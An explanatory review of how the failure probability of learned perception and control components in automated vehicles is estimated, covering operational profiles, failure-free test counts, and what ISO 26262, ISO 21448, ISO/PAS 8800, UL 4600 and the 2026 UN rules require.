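# Reliability assessment of learned perception and control in automated driving under standards and operational profiles

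## Learned driving components, reliability and the operational profile

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. Part of that software now consists of models trained on examples of roads and traffic. Assessing the reliability of such a learned component means estimating how often it will fail in actual use and how much confidence to place in that estimate. Safety standards and approval rules require evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they give little guidance on how to demonstrate a trained model's failure rate.

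Most of the statistical methods for assessing the reliability of learned driving components date from the 1980s and 1990s, when software engineers developed them for telephone switches and other conventional programs. The algebra applies to neural networks almost unchanged, but its assumptions are much harder to meet.

### What the learned parts do

Perception turns signals from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, for example that there is a pedestrian on the left or a red light ahead. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path. Control converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

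Learning is most entrenched in perception. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes a typical architecture whose perception subsystem has eight computer vision components. Other modules, which may also be learned, fuse their outputs and locate the vehicle. The planner can use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or traditional path-planning algorithms. Control can use standard control theory, learning, or a mixture. A "learned component" may therefore be anything from a single pedestrian detector to the module that decides when to merge.

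An ordinary software component has a written functional specification, and a tester can check the output against it. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for "there is a car in this image". The National Academies point out that the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. This set is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. The developer therefore has to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get a response between their two labels. This smoothness is hard to ensure for some learning algorithms.

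The resulting errors have several causes. The training data may have gaps. Learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on unusual ones. A model may rely on an accidental cue, as when a system for telling bears from dogs used the snow in the background. Human annotators forget to draw a box around an object or draw it in the wrong place. Code review does not reveal these problems. The available methods of formal proof cover narrow classes of input change and do not scale to large networks, so assessment has to rely on testing.

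### Reliability, and three things it is not

Software reliability is usually defined as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Lyu's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1990s handbook on the subject, takes this definition from an American standard. A failure is an event in which the software stops delivering the service its user expects, and a fault is the cause inside the software. When a trained network misses a pedestrian, the failure is clear, but there may be no single fault to identify, only a very large number of fitted weights.

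If a component has to respond on separate occasions, its reliability is naturally measured per occasion instead of per hour. A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must act correctly, such as one pedestrian to be detected. The *failure probability per demand* is the chance that the component fails on a demand picked at random from real use. Claims about whole vehicles usually use a *failure probability per mile*, the chance that a randomly chosen mile contains the defined failure, typically a crash of stated severity.

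Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the per-demand quantity for an image classifier as an integral:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the probability density that x is the next input to arrive. Integrating I(x)Op(x) over all possible inputs gives the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong.

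The error rate on a test set is a fair estimate of λ if the test set is a random sample of real use. Zhao and colleagues doubt that test sets usually meet this condition, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the model does well on every category, and a balanced set over-represents categories that are rare on the road.

Robustness is the degree to which a component's output stays correct when its input changes slightly. Definitions in the research literature vary, but as Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, they share only the idea that nearby inputs should get the *same* label, right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every picture, which is perfectly robust in this sense but useless. Even when the label must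 be right, robustness describes only the inputs close to one image, not how often the vehicle will meet images of that kind. Dong and colleagues draw a related distinction between debug testing, which looks for as many errors as possible, and assessment testing, which estimates how often errors will occur. Compiling a long list of adversarial images (inputs altered slightly to fool the model) is debug testing and does not give a failure probability.

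Safety concerns only the failures that can cause harm. In a traffic-light example from Zhao and colleagues, misreading red as green is a safety failure, whereas the reverse error affects performance. Dong and colleagues note that the same statistics apply to both kinds of claim, since the assessor decides which failures count and then estimates their probability. However, a component's failure probability is not enough to determine whether the vehicle is safe. A lidar may detect a pedestrian that the camera missed, and a planner may choose a dangerous action even if the detector is perfectly reliable.

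### The operational profile

Calculating reliability requires expressing the "specified environment" in the definition as numbers. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, did the most to make this possible. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, treated a running program's inputs as random and called the specification of those inputs and their relative frequencies the program's operational profile. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, traced the concept to a 1987 book he wrote with two colleagues, in which they aimed to make testing as realistic as possible so that the reliability figures would be realistic too.

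Later work usually cites Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, which set out a systematic way to determine a profile, largely for economic reasons. If the schedule runs out and the company ships the software anyway, testing by profile ensures that the most-used operations have had the most testing. A slide from Musa (1999) gives a profile for a telephone service, in which an answered voice call with no pager has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax call has 0.15. The probabilities of all the operations in the profile add up to 1.

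Testing with cases from such a profile is called statistical or operational testing. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, defines it as testing in which a random process produces the cases with the same probabilities as in actual use. Strigini and Littlewood consider it the only testing method that directly supports reliability estimates.

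A road vehicle's operational profile is a probability distribution over the conditions and inputs it will meet, since the vehicle has no clear list of operations. The practical approach is to divide these possibilities into *operating conditions*, such as rain at night on an urban road, and give each a share of use.

The operational profile differs from the *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which the developer designed the ADS to operate. The National Academies give the example of a system that operates only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. The ODD does not specify how often each condition occurs. Two fleets can therefore run the same software under the same ODD, one in a dry city and one in a wet city, and have different operational profiles and different reliability as a result. Lyu notes that even conventional software, which does not wear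 out, can become less reliable when its usage changes abruptly.

The operational profile can also differ from the ODD at the ODD's boundaries. A vehicle has to recognise when it has left its ODD, and if it uses a learned component to check for fog, that component will sometimes be wrong. The operational profile should therefore include some driving in fog even though the ODD excludes it. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) states the general principle that one has to characterise a population, including its infrequent and exceptional cases, before studying it.

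### Failure probability as a weighted sum

Once the operating conditions cover all use and do not overlap, the overall failure probability per demand is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where wᵢ is the share of demands that fall in condition i, and pᵢ is the failure probability in that condition. This is the law of total probability. Zhao and colleagues apply it to cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label, but it holds equally for coarse conditions.

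A hypothetical pedestrian detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and 1 in 100 in heavy rain at night. For simplicity, these are the only two conditions in this example.

| | Miss probability | Dry city: share | Dry city: contribution | Wet city: share | Wet city: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.000099 | 90% | 0.00009 |
| Heavy rain at night | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 | 10% | 0.001 |
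| Overall | | | about 0.0002 | | about 0.0011 |

The detector is the same in both columns, so its failure probability is more than five times higher in the wet city only because of where it operates.

Even in the dry city, the 1% of demands that occur in rain at night produce half of all misses. In the wet city, they produce over 90%. A tenfold improvement in clear weather would reduce the wet city's total miss rate only from 0.00109 to 0.00101, while the same improvement in rain at night would reduce it to 0.00019. A test set split evenly between clear weather and rain at night would overestimate the miss rate for both cities, at about 0.005, and one drawn only from clear days would underestimate it, at 0.0001.

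Each pᵢ in the formula is itself an average over the situations within a condition. "Heavy rain at night" covers well-lit shopping streets and unlit rural roads. If the mix of those roads changes, p₂ changes too, even if the weather shares stay the same. Using finer conditions helps but leaves fewer test demands in each.

### How many demands without a failure

Suppose the developer wants to claim that the failure probability per demand is at most p, and tests the component on n demands without seeing a failure. How large must n be?

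If the true failure probability were exactly p, the component would get one demand right with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is convincing when it would be unlikely for a component that bad. For a confidence level C, the requirement is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

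n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001 and C = 0.95, this is 2.9957 / 0.000100005, or 29,956 demands. For small p and 95% confidence, 3/p is a good approximation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same rule, giving 30,000 failure-free demands for 0.0001 at 95% confidence and 46,000 at 99%. Their table for continuously running software goes down to a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which requires 300 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or some 34,000 years on one machine. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a paper on the most critical software, places such requirements near or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate.

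The value p is then a *confidence bound*, which the true failure probability does not exceed, at the stated confidence and under stated assumptions. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Strictly, the derivation above shows only that a component worse than the bound would pass the test at most 1 time in 20. Finding the probability that *this* component meets the bound also requires an estimate of how likely it was to do so before the test began.

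A good component can also fail the test. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.00001, a tenth of the claimed figure, still has about a one in four chance of missing at least one pedestrian in the 29,956 demands. The dry-city detector from the table, with a failure probability of about 0.0002, would miss six on average.

Everything here rests on four assumptions.

The bound assumes that demands are independent, but video frames of the same pedestrian are not. If a camera takes ten frames a second and each pedestrian stays in view for five seconds, 30,000 frames show 600 pedestrians. If the detector's result on one frame largely determines its result on the next, a run without failures supports a bound of about 1 in 200 on the probability of failure, compared with 1 in 10,000 if all the frames were independent.

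**The demands come from the operational profile.** Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the test must be identical, not just similar, to the one in future use. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular input, in which the critical function routinely fails. Operating records that match future use except for the absence of that input would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a detector that never fails in clear weather could pass a clear-weather test of any length and still miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in wet city driving. Sometimes nobody knows which inputs matter. In another of their cases, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

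The test assumes that someone judges every outcome correctly. This may be simple for a classical safety function. For perception, the judge is usually a human annotator or another learned model. If the detector misses a dim figure at the kerb, an annotator is likely to miss it too, and the failure is not counted. When a claim of 1 in 10,000 allows no failures, a single unnoticed miss invalidates the result.

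Musa and Ackerman use a constant failure rate only where both the software and its operational profile remain unchanged, as with firmware installed permanently in a computer terminal. A failure during testing breaks this condition. Littlewood and Wright explain that safety-critical work commonly requires the removal of every known fault, so after a failure the test stops, engineers fix the software, and someone has to decide how long the next test should be. For a learned component, the fix normally means retraining, which can change the model's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure. This makes it hard to argue that the demands it passed before still count as evidence of its reliability.

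## What the technical standards ask for

The calculation of failure-free demands starts from a claimed failure probability, such as 1 in 10,000, which somebody has to choose. None of the six published documents on safety evidence for automated vehicles sets a failure probability for a learned component. The closest figures are the hourly failure rates in ISO 26262, which apply only to electronic hardware.

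Three of the documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divide the problem by cause. ISO 26262 covers broken hardware and software mistakes. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but still behave dangerously. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to artificial intelligence. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that some AI functions need only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, but that functions with cameras, lidar or radar also need ISO 21448. A learned pedestrian detector relies on such sensors, so all three documents apply to it.

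### ISO 26262 and faults

Under ISO 26262, engineers first list what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle. They then rate each hazardous event on three scales: severity (how serious the injury would be), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous), and controllability (how easily a driver or someone else could still prevent the harm). Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The top rating on all three scales gives ASIL D, and each step down on any scale lowers the ASIL by one level. Below ASIL A, only ordinary quality management is required.

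ISO 26262 accounts for frequency of use through exposure classes, but only coarsely. Its guidance assigns the highest class to situations that take up more than 10% of operating time, and the next class to those that take up 1 to 10%. Each hazardous event gets its own ASIL, and a safety requirement that covers several events takes the highest of their ASILs. The standard never combines the exposure classes in a weighted sum. A requirement to brake for pedestrians would therefore get its ASIL from ordinary city streets, and rain at night would not change it, even though rain at night produced at least half of the misses in the two-city example.

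ISO 26262 sets numerical limits for random hardware faults. On average over the vehicle's operating life, these faults must violate an ASIL D safety goal (a top-level safety requirement) fewer than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The limit for ASIL C is 10⁻⁷, and the standard recommends the same value for ASIL B. The design must also cover a minimum share of faults, which for ASIL D is 99% of those that could violate the goal on their own.

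Engineers check the ASIL D limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour by calculation rather than by driving. They add up the known failure rates of the parts and subtract the faults that built-in checks catch. If a processor has 100 dangerous faults per billion hours and its self-tests catch 99% of them, one per billion hours remains. That is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which uses up a tenth of the limit. The method works because manufacturers make the same chip in very large numbers and keep records of how it fails.

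For software, ISO 26262 lists development methods and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL, rather than assigning a failure rate. At ASIL D, for example, it highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. The reasoning is that software does not wear out, so every failure comes from a human mistake, and a more careful process leaves fewer mistakes.

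Most of these methods work poorly on neural networks. A typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph can execute nearly every line of its code. Complete code coverage therefore gives no information about how the network will handle the next photograph. The sensor failure modes in ISO 26262 also fit neural networks poorly. Skoglund and colleagues list them as signals that are out of range, offset, stuck at a valid value, or oscillating, but a detector can overlook a pedestrian without showing any of these faults.

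Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic conflict in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which reports on the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system. The system drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3, a person takes over only when the system requests it, rather than supervising all the time as at Level 2 and below. Their example requirement is that the system detects a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a distance error of at most 1 metre. Intensive testing will always turn up cases that violate this requirement. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, but with a perception system they can reduce the violations and never be sure that none remain.

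ISO 26262 also takes the specification of the function as given. If the specification does not require the vehicle to slow for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, and no safety requirement follows from it.

Engineers can often avoid the conflict by putting the safety requirement on a simpler component. Skoglund and colleagues do this for a learned model that estimates the charge of a car battery. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and blocks any model output that could lead to thermal runaway, in which the battery overheats uncontrollably. The monitor is simple enough for the usual ISO 26262 methods. Werling and colleagues describe a similar approach to lane keeping with a driver present. A limit on steering force, which needs no complex perception, guards against extreme steering movements, and the driver can correct mild ones.

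Skoglund and colleagues explain that the monitor in this arrangement must be able to step in for every failure mode of the complex part, or the complex part keeps some of the safety requirements. To catch a missed pedestrian, the monitor would have to detect the pedestrian itself, which would make it a second perception system with its own error rates.

### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

A detector's misses fall mainly under ISO 21448 (2022), which addresses *functional insufficiencies*, limits of performance or specification that can cause harm although nothing is broken. A *triggering condition* turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. For example, if a camera has poor contrast against bright light, a low sun behind a pedestrian can cause the vehicle to fail to brake.

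The evidence consists mostly of scenarios. Developers analyse the design for insufficiencies, list the conditions that could trigger them and test the vehicle in the hazardous scenarios they know. They then search for unknown scenarios, for example through long drives on public roads. They use what they find to revise the design, and continue this process after release through field monitoring.

A list of scenarios cannot show by itself that the remaining risk is low enough, so ISO 21448 requires an *acceptance criterion*, the level of remaining risk that counts as acceptable, and a *validation target*, the amount and result of testing that would show the vehicle meets it. The developer must set both. One common choice is to compare the system with the accident record of human drivers.

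An informative annex, which gives guidance without binding anyone, shows how to get from one to the other through a chain of conditional probabilities:

A = R · P(E) · P(C) · P(S)

A is the acceptable rate of harm per hour. R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E) is the chance that the behaviour happens in a situation where it can cause harm, P(C) is the chance that nobody then prevents the crash, and P(S) is the chance that the crash causes an injury of the stated severity.

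Take an emergency braking function that occasionally brakes for no reason, so that the car behind may run into it. The following numbers are hypothetical. The developer accepts 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour. Another car follows closely 10% of the time, its driver fails to avoid the crash in 10% of those cases, and 1% of the crashes cause a severe injury. Then

R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻⁴ per hour

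The function is allowed to brake for no reason once in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours without such an event would support that figure at 95% confidence, whereas testing the injury rate directly would need 300 million hours. The chain makes testing feasible, but its three probabilities need their own data, and any error in them directly affects the target.

P(E) accounts for frequency of use. If the fleet moves to denser traffic, where another car follows closely half the time, the permitted rate falls to a fifth of its previous value and the required test time rises to 150,000 hours.

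R is still a rate for the whole vehicle, and dividing it among components is harder. Werling and colleagues see no difficulty for a lane-keeping system with a driver present. They give one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours as a possible target, which takes about 3,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate at 95% confidence. From Level 3 upward, the driver is no longer a reliable fallback. ISO 21448 then suggests breaking the vehicle's criterion down into component performance, but Werling and colleagues write that it "stays vague on how to accomplish that". The standard mentions the methods they consider essential, such as simulating the vehicle in many randomly drawn situations, but doesn't explain them.

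Werling and colleagues built a framework to fill this gap, so they have some interest in finding one. But *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which comes from outside BMW, reports something similar. It finds that some of the earlier research it reviews does not address how to derive a learned model's requirements from the system's safety objectives. It also treats validation targets as the evidence needed to confirm, among other things, the model's safety-related performance.

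The boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is disputed. ISO 21448 justifies its separate vocabulary by stating that insufficiencies need different measures from faults. Werling and colleagues reply that other industries treat a sensor's insufficiency as a functional safety issue, and that no one *intends* a vehicle to miss a pedestrian. They also report that, in practice, two sets of documents have to be kept consistent and responsibility can get lost between them.

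### ISO/PAS 8800 and the learned component

ISO 21448 covers machine learning briefly, in part of an informative annex. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is 172 pages long. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full International Standard. This one covers AI in series-production road vehicles and concentrates on machine learning. It also applies to uses other than driving, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

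According to its introduction, it is impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. The developer instead has to build an assurance argument for the particular project. The document does not cover hazard and risk analysis, which remain under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard.

Parts of a single function can fall under different documents. Skoglund and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the trained model inside it, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional code that prepares the model's input. An assessor of a pedestrian detector might therefore examine image correction under ISO 26262 and the neural network under ISO/PAS 8800.

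The AI safety lifecycle starts when the designers of the surrounding system allocate safety requirements to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the other inputs to the requirements:

- the functional requirements
- the definition of the input space, which sets out what inputs the AI system has to handle
- the safety properties expected of the AI system
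- safety analyses
- insufficiencies that came to light in operation

Data collection, training and testing come next, and monitoring continues on the road. According to the lifecycle summary in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the evidence includes checks on the quality and coverage of the training and test data.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, designers may also have to go back and change what they demand of the AI system if suitable data is hard to find, the model performs poorly in new conditions, or the tests leave too much doubt. They could restrict the conditions in which the vehicle operates, or add a different type of sensor. A component target under this lifecycle is therefore partly negotiated. In the National Academies' account of the same trade-off, designers choose an accuracy target by weighing the cost of more data against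 the component's error rate and the expense of dealing with its errors elsewhere in the vehicle. They can estimate how much data they need from a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples.

ISO sells the full text, and the free preview only outlines the two clauses that matter most for reliability. Clause 8.6, "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", takes up about one page. Clause 9.5, on requirements for supervised learning (training on labelled examples), takes up about ten. Its headings cover the management of uncertainty, a more precise input space, limits on insufficient outputs, and the design of metrics and thresholds. A refinement along these lines might turn "detect pedestrians" into "detect at least a stated share of pedestrians over one metre tall, within 50 metres, in daylight", though the developer would still have to determine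 the share.

An annex of the specification collects typical performance metrics. Testers commonly use precision, the share of reported pedestrians who are really there, and recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports. Skoglund and colleagues include such metrics, with a confidence interval, among the suitable test methods for AI. One minus recall is a miss rate, but it may not match the miss rate in real use, because an input space definition, like an ODD, cannot ensure that the test set reflects that use. ISO's draft of August 2024 lists data distributions and shifts in them in its detailed table of contents, but not an operational profile.

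The same draft outlines an example assurance argument for supervised learning and marks where the developer should add reasons for confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A claim that the test images represent real traffic would be an obvious place to add such reasons.

Werling and colleagues raise a more serious objection than the missing profile. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates and assign them to the AI component. They argue that those two standards do not provide a way to do this for Level 3 systems. ISO's introduction supports the first point, since it leaves hazard and risk analysis to other documents. A developer who follows all three standards can therefore reach the test stage with a metric but no agreed way to calculate its threshold.

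The standards fit newer kinds of model even less well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and builds a safety argument around delayed steering, because these models can respond slowly. It finds the existing solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for this purpose. ISO/PAS 8800 has a few short sections on value alignment (whether a model acts as people intend), with suggestions such as reward modelling and robustness testing.

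ISO is already preparing a replacement for the specification, which it moved to the stage "to be revised" on 10 February 2026. ISO dropped a plan for a new PAS in two parts, and the catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* shows that it abandoned that part on 16 March. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms and concepts. *Part 2* will contain general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for machine learning.

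The numbers may instead appear in two companion projects that the German standards institute (DIN) lists as having begun on 2 June 2026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. Both are to be technical reports, a type of ISO document that informs but contains no requirements, so even a good method for measuring a detector's failure probability would be advisory.

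### UL 4600 and the safety case

Under UL 4600, which the American organisation UL first published in 2020, the developer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. As the National Academies describe it, every claim needs evidence and reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. UL 4600 contains long lists of topics that the argument has to address, and an independent assessor checks the result. The standard does not prescribe a design, a number of test miles or a pass mark for safety.

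Its main quantitative tool is the *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold that the developer ties to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, if the claim were that the detector misses no more than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in clear weather, the indicator would be the observed share of misses, and a value above the threshold would show that the claim, or an assumption behind it, is wrong. The number of hard braking events per 100 miles is not a safety performance indicator unless a claim depends on it.

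This link between number and claim is the best feature of UL 4600 for assessing reliability, because a reader can see what a measurement is supposed to prove. Indicators can also use data from vehicles in service, where the demands come from the real operational profile by definition. However, the developer picks the thresholds, so an argument can be complete in form and still rest on a threshold that is far too lenient, which only a competent assessor would catch.

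### ISO/TS 5083 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers complete Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation. A Level 4 system needs no person to take over within its ODD. The specification also uses a safety case. One section gives requirements and recommendations for defining risk acceptance criteria, but the table of contents lists every quantitative criterion, as well as validation by computing collision rates, as an "example solution". Developers may follow these examples or argue for safety in another way.

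ISO/TS 5083 adds a single informative annex on learned components, which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The document exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) is a technical report on AI and functional safety for all industries. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) summarises its draft as a description of properties, risk factors, methods and processes. The technical report usefully classifies AI by usage level, which describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function, and by technology class, which describes how far existing standards can show that the AI is safe. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and ISO gives the example of AI technology for which ISO 26262 suffices. A deep network for pedestrian detection would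 not fall into that class, because ISO 26262 fits it poorly. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts several ideas from the report but does not use its classes. The planned successor to the report, a technical specification called ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

### Whether fixed software can have a failure probability

ISO 26262 assigns failure rates to hardware but not to software, and many safety engineers think this is right in principle. The standard calls software failures *systematic*, meaning that each has a definite cause and only a change to the design or the development process removes it. A faulty program fails whenever it receives an input that triggers the fault, and only then. On this view, software failures have no randomness to measure. Engineers should remove the faults they know about, and they cannot count the rest.

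Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that it makes sense to give systematic software failures a probability. "Systematic" describes how a fault leads to a failure, not when failures happen. Even if the program never changes, nobody can predict in detail the demands it will face or know beforehand which of them will expose a fault. Its failures are therefore random events for anyone using it.

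This reply follows from the integral for λ, the failure probability per demand. I(x), which marks the inputs that the program gets wrong, is always 0 or 1, as the other side maintains, and all the randomness comes from Op(x). If a program fails on only one combination of inputs, and that combination makes up 1 in 10,000 demands, its failure probability per demand is 1 in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini are right about what a failure probability means. It is a property of a program and an operational profile together, so it can't be determined from the program alone. The remaining objections are practical. The profile may be unknown, the required testing may be infeasible (as Littlewood and Strigini accept for the most extreme targets), and a company might leave a known fault in place because the measured failure rate is low.

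The case for using probabilities is stronger for learned components than for conventional software. A programmer can usually find and correct a faulty line of code, but a perception model still makes errors after any amount of correction, and the National Academies call its error rates inherently statistical. Engineers therefore have to estimate how often the remaining errors occur. The validation targets in ISO 21448 already use an hourly rate for hazardous behaviour that may come entirely from software.

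Werling and colleagues treat misses in the same way as brake failures, as random events with an uncertain probability. In their example three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the vehicle brakes when at least two report one. In 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 was equally plausible before the test, the estimate for each sensor is its misses plus one, divided by the encounters plus two. That gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vehicle fails to brake when two or more sensors miss:

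p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. The hundredfold reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume for this first analysis. If heavy rain blinds two sensors together in 1 encounter out of 10,000, that rate alone is about nine times the calculated probability, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case.

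The standards' vocabulary does not yet fit learned components. ISO/TS 5083 defines a failure as a deviation from intended behaviour *due to a fault*, and a fault as an abnormal condition. A network that misses a pedestrian while running exactly as trained may have no abnormal condition, so an assessor could argue that the miss is not a failure. Anyone who quotes a failure probability for a learned component should therefore state which events count as failures.

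### The documents compared

| Document | Object assessed | Metric named | Number set? | Does frequency of use enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, hardware | Electronic hardware | Safety-goal violations per hour from random faults; share of faults covered | Yes, for example below 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D | Coarsely, through exposure ratings |
| ISO 26262, software | Software and its development process | Test coverage; development methods by ASIL | No failure rate | Only through the ASIL |
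| ISO 21448 | Vehicle function and its insufficiencies | Acceptance criterion; validation target | No, the developer sets both | Yes, through the chance of a situation where the behaviour can do harm |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system and trained model | Performance metrics and thresholds | No, the project sets them | Through data distributions; no heading for an operational profile |
| UL 4600 | Safety case | Safety performance indicators | No, the developer sets the thresholds | Yes, where indicators use data from service |
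| ISO/TS 5083 | Complete Level 3 or Level 4 system | Risk acceptance criterion; collision rate | No, quantitative criteria are examples | Indirectly, through collision rates |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, any industry | Usage level; technology class | No | No |

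## What approval authorities require

A manufacturer needs legal permission to put its vehicle on the road, even if it follows every ISO standard. Countries grant this permission in two main ways. Under *type approval*, which European countries and Japan use, a government authority examines a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Under *self-certification*, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the legal standards, and the regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards.

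In both cases the manufacturer supplies most of the reliability evidence. The one prominent risk figure is in EU law, but it is only indicative and applies to the whole vehicle rather than to a learned component.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes common technical rules, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted on two matching texts because its member countries belong to two treaties. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on one text, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the same rules to the 1998 Agreement.

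The text under the 1958 Agreement is a UN Regulation, so once one country has approved a vehicle type under it, the others accept that approval without further checks. The text under the 1998 Agreement is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), which serves as a model for national law but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

Press reports differed on when the rules would take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month". Francois Guichard, secretary of the working party that drafted the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

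Guichard's date is right for the 1958 Agreement. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026. It will enter into force on about 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notification. There are 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to stop it, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

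The 1998 Agreement has no common starting date for manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that the vote establishes a GTR. Each party should then begin to incorporate some or all of it into national law, and a party that cannot do so sends the World Forum a written explanation. The GTR binds manufacturers only once a country has incorporated it into law. The "one month" reported in the press matches the rules of neither treaty, though it may refer to the notification, which came five weeks after the vote.

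### The evidence in an application

Under the GTR, the manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in several ways, write a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), the World Forum's parent organisation, lists these as the four main parts of the GTR in its summary of the proposal, *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

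An audit of the safety management system examines the company's processes rather than the vehicle's driving. For a pedestrian detector, an auditor might ask who checks the labels on the training images, who decides that a retrained model is ready, and how a report of a missed pedestrian reaches the engineers. Good answers make a low failure rate more believable, but they do not establish what the rate is. ISO 26262 relies on development processes for software in much the same way.

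The safety case brings the evidence together, as it does under UL 4600. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the safety case has to justify the claim that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A manufacturer could support a claim about its detector with a long run of failure-free demands, a comparison with human drivers, or a second sensor that catches the detector's misses. The assessor has to decide whether the argument is sound.

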